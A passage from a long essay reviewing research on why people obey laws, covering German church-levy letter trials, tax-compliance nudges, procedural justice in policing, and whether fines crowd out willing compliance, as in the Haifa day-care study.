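Payments before the experiment did not fully support either side. According to *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary of the study by the research network J-PAL, about 21% of members paid what they owed or more. The other 79% paid too little, and 92% of these paid nothing, so nearly three-quarters of all members paid nothing. Allingham and Sandmo's model, which leaves out conscience, predicts that no one would pay. That prediction is wrong for the fifth of members who paid in full and right, or nearly right, for the rest.

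Most of the fifth who paid evidently had reasons other than fear of a check. In 2012 the researchers tested whether people paid because they did not know that the church never checked. As part of a trial with 35,603 people, the church sent out its usual letter and 12 new versions at random, one of which stated that the church did not verify anyone's income. Dwenger and colleagues report in a 2014 draft of the study that this statement had only a small effect on compliance.

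Some members who paid may have been giving to charity, since the church welcomed overpayments and most of the money stayed in the member's own parish. But payments clustered sharply at the exact amount owed. Dwenger and colleagues attribute this to a sense of duty to comply with the law. Someone who enjoyed giving, or felt a little guiltier for every euro she withheld, would have no particular reason to stop at the legal amount. The clustering is good evidence for their interpretation, although the table of rates may also have given people who wanted to pay something a convenient figure.

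In other versions of the letter, the church threatened to check one member in ten, one in five or one in two. In another, it said it would check half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. People who had underpaid the year before responded strongly to the threats, and most strongly to the last one, presumably because it offered them a cheap way to avoid a check. Donors, who had been paying more than they owed, hardly reacted. The published study found no sign that the threats had crowded out anyone's willingness to pay. The church carried out the checks it had promised but fined nobody, so people were responding to what they imagined might happen.

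Not all the evasion was calculated, since some previous underpayers had apparently not read past the first page of their letter. A shorter letter, with the deadline and rates on the front page, made previous underpayers 2.7% less likely to evade and raised the amount they paid by 43.4%, though from a very low starting point.

The trial shows that some people can obey a law out of fear while others obey the same law out of duty. The 21% figure is much less useful for estimating how many people would pay income tax without enforcement. It may be too high for that purpose because the sums were small and a church may inspire more loyalty than a tax office, although fewer than 9% of these members attended services. It may also be too low, because people may not regard an unenforced payment as a tax. When the church offered some members a chance to win a prize or have their names printed in a newspaper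 if they paid, previous underpayers became slightly more likely to evade. Dwenger and colleagues suspect that the offers made the tax seem voluntary. If years without enforcement had the same effect, the trial understates how many people feel a duty to pay taxes that the state treats as compulsory.

### Letters from the tax office

Many governments have since run trials of this kind with ordinary taxes. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025), a meta-analysis in *The Economic Journal*, combines their results, using a main sample of 270 estimates from 53 papers. Each trial randomly assigned taxpayers to receive different messages, or none, and most messages were of three types. Plain reminders gave the deadline and perhaps a telephone number. Morale messages appealed to moral obligation, described what taxes pay for, or pointed out that most people pay. Deterrence messages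 mentioned audits or penalties.

| Message | Average effect | Approximate share who comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
| Plain reminder | +2.7 points | 28% |
| Morale message | A further 1.4 points | 29% |
| Deterrence message | 3.2 points more than a reminder | 31% |

Threats therefore added more than twice as much to compliance as appeals to morale, and all three kinds of appeal fell well short of them. This favours the deterrence view, but all the effects are small. On average, about seven in ten people who received a threatening letter still had not complied. A plain reminder raised compliance by nearly as much as adding a threat raised it further, which suggests that a fair amount of non-compliance is due to forgetfulness.

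Antinyan and Asatryan explain that the starting figure of 25% is low because more than half the estimates come from trials on people who were already late, so it is not the share of all people who pay their taxes. Effects were larger in that group and in the very short run, so a letter to the whole population would probably achieve less over a year than the table suggests. Researchers also appear to have been more likely to report results that were statistically significant or in the expected direction. An earlier comparison of nudges in several fields found that effects in trials run by government units were about one-sixth as large as in academic trials, and attributed much of the difference to publication bias.

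A trial on late payers leaves out most of the people whom duty moves, because someone who already feels a strong duty to pay has usually paid. The 1.4 points therefore do not show that legitimacy matters less than half as much as fear. Dwenger and colleagues similarly note that their own letters could detect only motives that a letter could change. The donors in Bavaria had strong reasons to pay that no message had given them. The same limit applies to fear. Someone who has never considered cheating because she assumes she would be caught will not respond to a threatening letter, so the 3.2 points do not include her fear.

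A letter also changes beliefs about audits much more easily than beliefs about rightful authority. Antinyan and Asatryan accept that this may be a reason for their result. The tax office decides whom to audit, so people have reason to believe it when it announces more audits. But people draw on years of dealing with the tax office and the rest of the government to judge whether it deserves to be obeyed. A taxpayer who thinks officials are corrupt is unlikely to change her mind because they send her a letter reminding her of her duty.

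Most morale messages do not mention legitimacy. In one Swiss trial, the local authority told residents that their taxes helped to keep the town attractive. A resident could accept this argument about the benefits of paying without thinking that the authority had any right to command her. Messages about other people's honesty come closer to testing Levi's account of conditional taxpayers, but they work only if people believe them. In Bavaria, the church told some members the average amount that people had paid the year before. Most members paid nothing, so this figure may have done little to encourage payment.

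Finally, the categories overlap. A polite letter can hint at punishment, and a threat can also reassure people that others will have to pay. In its audit letters, the church explained that checks were necessary "to ensure a fair tax collection", and a member who disliked paying while others cheated might have paid because of that assurance. A trial that changed how officials treated people but kept the threat the same would test legitimacy much better than one that changed only the wording of letters.

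### Obeying the law and agreeing with it

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Do People Obey the Law?* (2014) that people are less willing to obey authority than conventional wisdom supposes. His book *The Force of Law* (2015) develops the case and disputes the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is. New Rambler Review's *Coercion and the Law* notes that Hart gave no evidence that such people exist. Tyler's research seemed to provide that evidence by showing that people follow the law even when they have little reason to fear punishment.

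Schauer replies that acting consistently with the law is different from obeying it. Most people would not murder their neighbours even if murder were legal, so although they comply with the law against murder, it does not affect what they do. He thinks someone obeys the law only when it leads her to act differently from how her own morality and interests would have led her to act. Setting aside everything people would have done anyway leaves far less compliance, and Schauer suspects that sanctions account for most of it. The economist Rasmusen (2015), reviewing the book, similarly concluded that coercion seems to dominate where law does more than express morality, although he included among coercion's effects its support for norms that people have internalised.

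People who agree about why everyone complies with a law can still disagree about how much obedience fear explains, because they define obedience differently. In an invented example, 100 people pass an unattended shop. Of these, 85 would never steal, 10 hold back because of a camera, 3 hold back only because theft is illegal, and 2 steal. If everyone who complies counts as obeying, fear explains 10 of 98 cases, or about 10%. The share rises to 10 of 13, or about 77%, if obedience includes only people whose behaviour the law or its enforcement changed.

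Schauer's definition is useful, but morality and law are not always easy to separate. *How to Explain Things with Force*, a 2016 review of his book in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that his argument assumes moral reasons exist independently of law. That is plausible for murder but much less so for tax. Nobody has a moral duty to send the government exactly 30% of her income until a law sets the rate. Once it does, a taxpayer may think it wrong to make others cover her share, and it is unclear whether she is then obeying the law or following her own morality. The Bavarians who paid exactly what they owed are an awkward case for Schauer for the same reason. Without the law, they might have given the church something, but they would have had no reason to choose that amount.

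In *Understanding the Force of Law*, Tyler (2015) also replies that social science shows moral values and legitimacy to be the two central influences on everyday compliance, and that Schauer gives no good reason for preferring social norms in the model he proposes at the end of his book. In Tyler's Chicago study, legitimacy influenced compliance independently of moral agreement, which suggests that it is not just another name for it.

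This rebuts the strong claim that apparent obedience is nothing but agreement or fear. It is weaker evidence against the more moderate claim that agreement accounts for most apparent obedience, because morality was the strongest influence in Chicago, and complying out of moral agreement is not obedience on Schauer's definition. A few survey questions also can't fully measure people's moral views, so some of the effect that Tyler attributes to legitimacy may be agreement that his questions missed. The traffic-light game of Gächter and colleagues avoids this problem because nobody has a moral view about when a circle should cross a screen. Most participants still waited, even without a threat.

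## Whether fair treatment makes people obey

If some people obey the law out of duty, a government that wants more obedience needs to know where that duty comes from. Tyler argues that it comes from fair treatment, and police departments have acted on this idea. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher 2019) describes how Chicago set out to train thousands of patrol officers in the approach.

A police chief who pays for training in fair treatment is relying on four separate claims: that the training changes how officers behave, that people notice and come to see the police as more legitimate, that this belief makes them more law-abiding, and that crime falls as a result. Officers could become more courteous without changing what anyone thinks of the police, and people who think better of the police might still speed. Crime could also fall for another reason, such as trained officers spending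 more time on the streets with the most crime. Evidence for one of these claims therefore does little to support the others.

### What surveys have found

Most of the evidence is correlational. A meta-analysis of 64 studies (95 samples) from 1990 to early 2018 examined perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance together. People who thought the authorities were fair tended to see them as more legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate tended to comply more. Fairness also had a fairly weak link with compliance that did not run through legitimacy. In the longitudinal studies alone, which question the same people more than once, this direct link was no longer statistically significant, but the links between fairness and legitimacy and between legitimacy and compliance remained.

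Tyler's theory doesn't require a direct link between fair treatment and compliance, because it holds that fair treatment works by making authorities legitimate. A direct link may also exist but be too weak to detect in the smaller set of longitudinal studies.

A later meta-analysis covers 123 studies and 200,966 people, but it examines only the relation between fair policing and police legitimacy. The correlation is .41, so opinions about fairness account for about 17% of the variation in legitimacy, and it is stronger among younger people and in more developed countries. *A test of procedural justice theory in 30 countries* (2026) used nationally representative surveys to study cooperation rather than compliance. It found that the theory held in most places, but most strongly where people regard fair policing as normal. Hamilton's suspicion that the theory depends on stable and prosperous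 societies looks partly right.

### Which way the influence runs

In 2017 Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the common view that research had shown that fair treatment makes people obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reached much the same conclusion after reviewing newer studies. One difficulty is that people's compliance may shape their opinions of the police. A man who shoplifts, for example, may excuse himself by deciding that the police are unfair and have no right to judge him. Another difficulty is that a third factor may shape both compliance and opinions. Thacher suggests that people who became committed to the social order early in life may view the police too favourably and also defer to the law.

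Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 people grew up with such a commitment. Of these, 80% think the police are fair and 80% obey the law. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Within each half, people who think the police are fair are no more likely to obey than those who do not. But across all 100 people, 68% of those who think the police are fair obey the law, compared with 32% of those who do not. Researchers who did not ask about upbringing would find a strong correlation, but a police chief who tried to increase obedience by making the police seem fairer would fail.

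Tyler largely accepted that there were too few experiments on policing to settle the matter. One attempt to test for reverse causation used a survey that had followed teenagers in New Hampshire for several years. In the winter of 2011–12, almost 400 of them read about a young person who asks a police officer for a permit. The officer always refuses, but in some versions he listens first, and in some he decides impartially. Surveys up to 31 months earlier had measured how legitimate each participant thought the police were and how often each had broken the law.

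The officer's conduct almost entirely determined how fair the teenagers thought he was. Those with more general respect for the police did not rate him as fairer, which counts against the idea that such respect makes people see fairness whatever an officer does. The results for law-breaking were less clear. Participants who had reported more offences 31 months or one month before the experiment rated the officer as less fair, but offences reported 17 months before made no difference. Nobody has a good explanation for that pattern, and it may be chance.

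Earlier respect for the police did affect whether participants thought this officer was legitimate, even after almost three years. A single encounter seems to adjust an opinion people already hold. *General views and encounter specific information*, another experiment with written scenarios, found a larger role for existing opinions of the police, which did predict how fair people thought an encounter was but mattered less when the officer gave more signs of fairness. Perhaps people rely on what they already think when an officer's conduct is ambiguous, as it often is in real life.

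These experiments make it unlikely that the correlation between fairness and legitimacy is entirely spurious, but they do not address Nagin and Telep's main complaint, which is about compliance.

### Whether people notice fair conduct

The easiest way to test whether fair treatment changes opinions is to describe an encounter and vary how the officer behaves. In a 2025 experiment of this type, *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, participants who considered a fair encounter rated the police's legitimacy at 3.28 on average, compared with 2.80 among those who considered an unfair one, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

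Gaps of this size probably exaggerate what a police force could achieve. Nivette, Naegel and Stan (2022), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, reviewed 20 such experiments and found that most compared extremes of fair and unfair treatment, a choice few police chiefs face. Most also used convenience samples, and many ignored what else readers might infer from an officer's manner. If an officer shouts at a driver, readers may assume that the driver did something serious or that the stop happened in a dangerous neighbourhood. Their lower opinion of the police could then come partly from these assumptions.

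Researchers can check for this with placebo questions, which ask about things the description never mentioned. If readers of the rude version answer them differently from readers of the polite one, the description has changed more than it was supposed to. Nivette and van der Vegt (2025) used this check in *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, with 12 versions of a traffic stop and a representative sample of 2,003 American adults. Better treatment raised the perceived legitimacy of the police, but the placebo questions and people's written explanations revealed several problems that limit how much of this effect the theory can explain.

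The Dutch version of the experiment, *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026), had a similar result. Fair treatment was associated with higher legitimacy in that encounter, but a placebo test failed, so the effect did not come only from the treatment.

Trials with real drivers avoid this problem. In *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, Mazerolle, Antrobus, Tyler and colleagues report on a trial at drink-driving checkpoints in Queensland, Australia. An ordinary stop lasted about 20 seconds and consisted of little more than instructions for blowing into the breathalyser. Officers followed a script with drivers in the treatment group. They explained why they were there, citing the number of road deaths, and said the stop was random. They also asked what the police should concentrate on and thanked drivers for their time.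 According to Thacher, the script had modest effects on how fair drivers thought the police were and on their self-reported compliance.

A Scottish trial based on the same idea found no such benefit. *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality* (Pósch, 2018) describes the trial as an implementation failure. If officers did not deliver the treatment as planned, the trial is poor evidence against the theory. The result is more worrying for a police chief, who would have to rely on similar officers without help from researchers.

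The most recent roadside trial took more care to ensure that officers delivered the intended treatment. In *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)*, Sahin, Caplan and colleagues (2025) worked with police in two New Jersey towns, who stopped 1,423 speeding drivers between November 2022 and June 2024. At each stop, the officer drew a card from a shuffled stack to find out whether to behave as usual or follow a new protocol. Under the protocol, officers had a respectful two-way conversation with the driver, showed crash statistics and maps for the area, and gave the driver a code to watch the body-camera footage online. The researchers used language models to compare transcripts with the script, and confirmed that officers talked differently in the two groups.

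Drivers then answered a survey at the roadside. On a five-point scale, those in the new group scored 4.43 for how obliged they felt to obey the police and the law, compared with 4.31 in the other group. For the legitimacy of the stop, the scores were 4.88 and 4.79. Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation, well below the half a standard deviation in the experiment with an unfair officer. One reason is that drivers in ordinary stops already gave nearly the highest possible score, which left little room for improvement.

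Sahin and colleagues write that the protocol improves compliance with police directives, but they measured only how drivers felt about obeying, not whether they slowed down the following week. Only 55% of drivers completed the survey, and the officer who had just stopped them introduced the surveyor. The trial also cannot separate the effect of courtesy from that of access to the footage, which might improve opinions of the police even if officers were curt.

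Outside trials, the link between what officers do and what people perceive is weak. Terpstra (2021) compared observers' records of 218 Dutch police stops of moped riders with the riders' own opinions. Riders who were treated more fairly, according to the observers, did not think the police were any fairer. Kooistra, Nivette and Dirkzwager (2025) also note that observers' assessments of police behaviour correlate only weakly with citizens' perceptions of it. Thacher cites an American study of video footage in which the outcome of an encounter affected trust in the police much more than observed fairness did.

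There is good evidence that people judge an encounter with the police partly by how the officer behaves, at least when differences in behavior are obvious or the officer is following a script. There is only weak evidence that everyday improvements in officers' manner change what people think of the police in general.

### Whether a better opinion leads to obedience

In the American experiment by Nivette and van der Vegt, good treatment raised perceived legitimacy but had no detectable effect on whether people said they would comply. An earlier draft, *Evaluating the causal mechanisms to police legitimacy and compliance* (2024), offers one explanation. Some participants wrote that they would obey the officer even if they disagreed with him, because they feared that the situation might escalate and endanger them. If people intend to obey a rude officer out of fear, a polite one cannot make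 them much more obedient. Dutch participants more often wrote that they would comply because of social norms and expectations rather than anything the officer had done.

This is a narrow test of Tyler's theory, which is mainly about what people do once the police have gone. Few people would argue with an armed officer at the roadside, whatever they thought of him, so the lack of an effect there does not rule out an effect on speeding or tax evasion.

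Other experiments are more favourable. In an online experiment with 50 realistic rules, ranging from very popular to very unpopular, participants were more likely to endorse and comply with a rule if a legitimate authority had set it, however good or bad the rule itself seemed. Pósch, who reanalysed the Scottish trial and ran several online experiments in Britain and the United States, concluded that most of his causal evidence was consistent with Tyler's theory. He found that people's felt duty to obey affected their compliance, while their sense of sharing values with the police affected their willingness to cooperate with them. But Jackson's analysis of the Scottish data linked both felt duty and shared values to compliance.

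Researchers also disagree about why fairness matters to people. Tyler thinks people take fair treatment as a sign that they are valued members of a group. The meta-analysis of 123 studies found some support for this. Identification with the group accounted for part of the correlation between fairness and legitimacy, though only 19 samples had the data to test it. In Pósch's experiments, a personal sense of power explained the effect, and social identity did not. If Pósch is right, an officer who listens to a driver wins her respect by giving her some influence over what happens, and telling her that she belongs to the community would be less effective.

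Almost all these studies ask people what they would do. Laboratory experiments can observe what people do with money at stake, but they have trouble isolating the effect of legitimacy because, as Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022) point out in *Identifying legitimacy*, whatever makes an authority more legitimate usually changes people's material incentives as well.

Suppose careless police ticket 10% of drivers, whether or not they speed. Speeding then adds nothing to a driver's risk of a ticket. If the police become more accurate, so that they ticket 20% of speeders and nobody else, drivers may well respect them more. But speeding now raises a driver's risk of a ticket from zero to 20%. If drivers slow down, they could be doing so out of respect for the police or fear of getting caught. Reforms that make enforcement fairer to the innocent often strengthen deterrence too, and researchers cannot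 separate the two effects using ordinary data on compliance.

An earlier experiment, *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015), dealt with this by observing people who were not facing punishment. Participants acting as citizens chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Another participant, the authority, could then choose one citizen to punish. The remaining citizens could help or hinder the authority, and their choices gave the researchers a behavioural measure of legitimacy.

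When citizens could see what the authority was doing, they were more willing to help one who earned a fixed salary than one who personally kept the penalties, even after the researchers controlled for what citizens stood to gain. When the authority's decisions were harder to observe, support for salaried authorities fell, but support for those who profited from penalties did not, perhaps because citizens already assumed that these authorities were acting badly.

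The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the fairness of an institution for its own sake. But it measured whether people helped an authority, which is cooperation rather than compliance, and it changed how enforcers were paid and observed, not how politely they treated people. The claim that a higher opinion of the police makes people more law-abiding still rests mainly on correlations and stated intentions. The longitudinal studies make it plausible, and the effect could well be real but small.

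### Forty hours of training

Only one randomised trial has traced the effects of police training all the way to crime in the places where crime is concentrated. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues selected 120 high-crime residential streets, 40 each in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and randomly assigned half the streets in each city to patrols by officers trained in procedural justice. Telep, who helped to run the trial, is a sceptic like Nagin.

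In the trial, the researchers paired 28 patrol officers by background and experience, then picked one of each pair at random for 40 hours of training in procedural justice. These officers practised with role-play, studied the history of distrust of the police, and learned to apply the approach to people with mental health problems. They had an hour's refresher about three months later. The other 14 received only a half-day course on policing hot spots. Both groups then patrolled their own streets for nine months.

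Observers who did not know which officers had taken the longer course rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions. The trained officers gave people more chance to be heard, and were more neutral and more respectful. Their overall score for fair conduct was about 0.4 standard deviations higher, and they were disrespectful much less often. The difference was not statistically significant only for trustworthy motives, which are hard to observe.

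This is fairly good evidence that intensive training can change how officers behave. But only 14 officers were trained, and when an observer rode with them, they knew what good conduct was supposed to look like. Thacher cites a detailed study of two police agencies in New York State whose researchers doubted that managers could get a whole force to treat people fairly, because fair conduct is ambiguous and hard to monitor. A department that replaced the 40 hours of training with an online module would have even less reason to expect the same result.

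The effects on residents and crime were more mixed. The table compares streets with trained officers to streets with the others.

| Outcome | Difference on streets with trained officers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests by the officers in the trial | More than 60% lower | Yes |
| Residents' view of police fairness | Almost none | No |
| Residents' view of police legitimacy | Almost none | No |
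| Belief that police harass or mistreat people | Lower by 0.47 standard deviations | Yes |
| Belief that police use too much force | Lower by 0.34 standard deviations | Yes, on a one-sided test |
| Recorded crime during the nine months | 14% lower | Yes |
| Recorded crime in the six months afterwards | 10% lower | No |
| Residents' calls about crime during the nine months | 9% lower | No |
| Residents' calls in the six months afterwards | 5% lower | No |

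The trained officers behaved more fairly and recorded crime fell, but legitimacy, the middle link in Tyler's causal chain, did not change. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings do not support that chain. If the training did reduce crime, it seems to have done so in some other way.

The trial could have missed a change in legitimacy, though. Ordinary patrol officers continued to answer emergency calls on the same streets, which Weisburd and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the result. The trained officers supplied only about half of all police time on their streets in Tucson and Cambridge, and about 61% in Houston, so a resident they treated courteously might have been treated rudely by another officer. The researchers also interviewed about seven residents per street, many of whom may never have spoken to a trained officer. The people whose behaviour matters most for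 crime would be a small part of such a sample. The trial could also reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, roughly the size of the improvements in New Jersey.

These explanations have a weakness, because the same residents became less likely to think that the police harassed people, even though untrained officers were still on the street. Perhaps residents notice when harassment stops more easily than they notice good manners, or perhaps specific questions about mistreatment detect changes that general questions about legitimacy miss.

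The 14% fall in crime is less certain than it looks, because recorded crime depends on officers writing reports, and officers who make fewer arrests may write fewer of them, particularly for drugs and disorder. Residents' calls do not have this problem, but they fell by so little that the drop could be due to chance. Weisburd and colleagues reply that in Cambridge the police made few arrests in either group, yet recorded crime fell more than average. This is a reasonable point, although the differences between cities were not statistically significant either.

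Deterrence theory could also explain why there is no sign of more crime despite a 60% drop in arrests. Both groups of officers spent similar amounts of time on their streets. If officers deter mainly by being visible, as Nagin thinks, the threat was much the same on both sets of streets, and the extra arrests on one set may have achieved very little.

The evidence that procedural justice reforms reduce crime is weak, consisting of one fall in one measure that did not clearly last. Nagin and Telep doubt that fair treatment will ever do much to reduce crimes such as assault and burglary, which almost everyone already considers wrong. They would prefer police forces to treat people fairly because fairness has social value in its own right, and to expect only modest effects on compliance.

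### What the police do and how they do it

Thacher mainly criticizes the theory for directing attention to how the police use their power and away from whether they should use it at all. His leading example is Garry McCarthy, a former head of the Chicago police, who summed up procedural justice as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it." McCarthy wanted officers to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain why they had stopped them, which he called "selling" the stop. During his first two years in charge, recorded street stops roughly tripled.

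In Milwaukee, chief Edward Flynn also wanted more stops, but he told officers to give warnings instead of tickets where possible and to avoid intrusive searches. The department's surveys had shown that people's support depended a good deal on whether a stop ended in a ticket or a search. Both cities encouraged courtesy, but only Milwaukee tried to reduce the burden its stops placed on people. Thacher argues that research on procedural justice has never shown that Chicago's approach wins more trust than Milwaukee's.

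The usual surveys make it hard to test whether people care more about procedures than outcomes. Thacher cites an analysis in which answers about whether officers listen before deciding, or act on personal feelings, correlated more strongly with answers about fair outcomes than with those about fair procedure. The roadside trials can't test the claim either, because they changed how officers treated drivers, not whom they stopped or whether the stop was lawful. Every stop at a random checkpoint is lawful, and most drivers presumably leave without a penalty.

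The three-city trial has the opposite problem. The training made officers more respectful, but it also led them to arrest far fewer people. Residents may have thought the police less abusive because they saw fewer of their neighbours arrested. To separate the two effects, a trial would need some officers who are courteous but arrest as many people as before, and others who treat people as usual but arrest fewer.

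A 2025 series of experiments, *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, varied procedure separately from the substance of the law. In one experiment, 272 people with criminal records considered a case in which the procedure was more or less fair and the punished act was one they agreed or disagreed with. People who agreed with the act thought the punisher much less legitimate. Fair procedure cannot easily preserve an authority's legitimacy when the authority punishes people for things the public thinks are right.

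Selected historical cases also give Thacher some support. In the late 19th century, federal agents who enforced the American liquor tax met such hostility that neighbours warned illegal distillers when the agents were coming, and few people would serve as witnesses. The agency eventually won cooperation by pursuing only those who knowingly broke the law, offering clemency and seizing less property. In London, the early police were famous for politeness and restraint, but they also learned which offences to ignore in each neighbourhood. Thacher knows of no historical case in which fair procedure alone made a comparable difference.

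He also has a moral objection. Robert Peel, who founded the London police, first worked on policing in Ireland, where he had to impose British authority on a reluctant Catholic population. Polite and impartial officers were useful to him because the public had so little say in the laws. A technique that wins obedience regardless of the law's content could serve an unjust government just as well. It may also stop working if people begin to suspect that officers are only pretending to listen.

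Thacher accepts Tyler's point that a diverse society sometimes has to get people to obey laws they disagree with. But he thinks governments should first try to reduce the disagreement, by adapting enforcement to local expectations or regulating less of people's lives. Where the law still has to override people's views, he wants governments to intervene as little as possible.

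## Whether penalties weaken willing obedience

A penalty or reward can weaken a person's own motive to comply with the law, an effect known as crowding out. A government that adds penalties may therefore lose some willing compliance, even if fear leads other people to comply. In Levi's theory, however, willing taxpayers need penalties as assurance that others will pay.

Crowding out is easy to miss because compliance can still rise if the penalty deters enough other people. Suppose that 90 of 100 parents collect their children from day care on time out of consideration for the teachers, and 10 are always late. A new fine makes 6 of the latecomers punctual. If 15 of the considerate parents decide they can now be late for a fee, the number of late parents rises from 10 to 19. If only 4 do, it falls to 8, and the fine looks like a success although it has reduced some parents' goodwill.

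### The day-care fine

In the most famous study of crowding out, parents came late more often after day-care centres began fining them for it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (just under $3) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

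| Late pickups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness increased over the first few weeks of the fine, then settled at about twice its old level and stayed there after the fine ended.

One explanation is that the fine set a price. Parents had thought of the waiting teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Once lateness cost 10 shekels, they saw the waiting as a service they could buy as often as they liked, without guilt. This does not explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini must also assume that people who have come to see something as a commodity keep seeing it that way.

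Their other explanation is that parents learned from the fine how lenient the owner was. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents did not know what she would do if they were late too often. She might even expel the child. By announcing a small fine, she showed that she would do nothing worse, and parents still believed this after she withdrew it. This explanation fits all three rows of the table. If it is right, the parents' original punctuality rested partly on fear, and the fine weakened deterrence rather than goodwill. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which explanation was correct, so the study is much weaker evidence of crowding out than its fame suggests.

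The effect is also hard to reproduce. In later online surveys, respondents read about a similar day-care centre, or about reporting income for tax, and said what they would do. In both cases, fines made them less inclined to break the rule, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. They showed very little sign of losing their social motives. These were only stated intentions, though, and it is easier to say you would be punctual than to be punctual.

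In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents for late pickups at its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin 2014) reports that late pickups fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96. The 2012 estimate is based on the 11 centres that had kept proper records. At those 11, late pickups fell from 271 in January to May 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013, though they rose at three of the centres. There was no comparison group of centres without fines. Directors also recorded lateness more carefully in 2013, which would have made the fall look smaller than it was.

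The fine in Asnières differed from the one in Haifa in almost every respect. A working group that included parents spent a year designing it. The town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the cost. Parents paid between €1 and €10 for each quarter of an hour, depending on their income, and the town could exclude the children of persistent offenders, though it didn't specify exactly when. Deschamps and Pénin think all of this mattered. The vague threat of exclusion preserved the uncertainty that the Haifa fine may have removed. But with so many differences, the comparison cannot show which of them made the fine work.

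### Distrust and the weakly motivated

People may also take a penalty as a sign of distrust. Deschamps and Pénin cite laboratory experiments in which monetary incentives created a hostile atmosphere and made participants less willing to return a favour. They also cite an experiment by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions reduced cooperation in groups whose members had trusted one another, perhaps because the players inferred that they could not rely on the others. This is Levi's assurance argument in reverse, since a taxpayer who hears about a crackdown may conclude that more people cheat than she had thought.

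However, in another laboratory study, *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, even small fines significantly increased cooperation, although a selfish player would still have earned more by contributing nothing and paying the fine. The researchers suggest that the fines drew attention to misbehaviour.

Legal penalties may also reduce the disapproval that violators face from other people. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) reports an experiment in which participants did less to enforce a norm themselves when the law punished violations, though compliance still rose overall. A neighbour who leaves litterers to the council is no less willing to use a bin, whereas the day-care parents may have become less willing to comply themselves.

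Two field experiments with German church levies show that the effect of penalties depends heavily on who is being asked to pay. In the Protestant trial, the threat of checks raised payments, with no sign that it crowded out willing payment. *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?* (Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke 2016) then studied a Catholic levy in another part of Bavaria. The levy was legally a tax of up to €15 a year, but for decades the church had asked for it as a donation. In 2013 the church sent different letters at random to nearly 40,000 members. One letter called the levy a donation, another called it a compulsory tax, and a third explained that it was legally a tax but that the church chose to treat it as voluntary.

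Boyer and colleagues had eight years of payment records, so they knew how willing each person had been to pay before anyone mentioned a legal duty. Most people had never paid. Among those who had paid regularly, neither tax letter made any difference. People who had paid in only one of the eight years were 5.6 percentage points less likely to pay after the "voluntary tax" letter than after the donation letter, a fall of about 19%. The compulsory letter had no significant effect on them. Among people who had never paid, the compulsory letter raised the chance of paying by 0.6 percentage points, or about a quarter. The average effects across the whole sample were small and not significant.

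Boyer and colleagues conclude that mentioning a tax crowded out weak motives, but that a binding obligation made up for the loss. This is plausible, though the difference between the two tax letters was not itself statistically significant for the average past giver. The experiment is also weak evidence about penalties, because none of the letters threatened one and the church punished nobody. It is better evidence that a letter that invokes the law and then waives it may spoil the pleasure of giving without creating a duty to pay.

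People who have already broken a rule may have little goodwill to lose. Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020), in *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*, randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets. Emphasising the penalties for late payment significantly and persistently raised payment rates, while emphasising only the deadline did not. Any resentment the warnings caused did not outweigh this effect.

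### Punishing what people think is right

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman argued in his theory of defiance that punishment can also provoke offending. People who think a sanction unjust and feel few ties to whoever imposes it may offend more, out of pride or anger rather than calculation. Arrest could therefore deter some people and provoke others, and a study that measured only the average effect might find none.

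The five experiments in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* tested a related idea on onlookers. In the first, 528 participants read that the police had given a man a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service for protesting with a megaphone in a park. Half read that he was protesting against government corruption, and half against laws banning animal cruelty. Participants then imagined that this police department was their own and rated how far they would comply with its orders and improve their behaviour if it penalised them. The average rating was 4.78 out of 7 for those who read about the corruption protest and 5.49 for those who read about the protest against animal cruelty laws.

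The effect extended to a rule unrelated to John. In the second experiment, the same police began to enforce closing hours in the park, and willingness to comply averaged 5.48 among people who had read about the corruption protest and 5.93 among the rest. A story about government corruption might make any police force look bad, so in the last experiment John handed out fliers without a permit, either against littering or in favour of people's freedom to litter. The gap was much the same as in the first experiment (4.60 compared with 5.12), and it was widest among people with criminal records (4.31 compared with 5.24).

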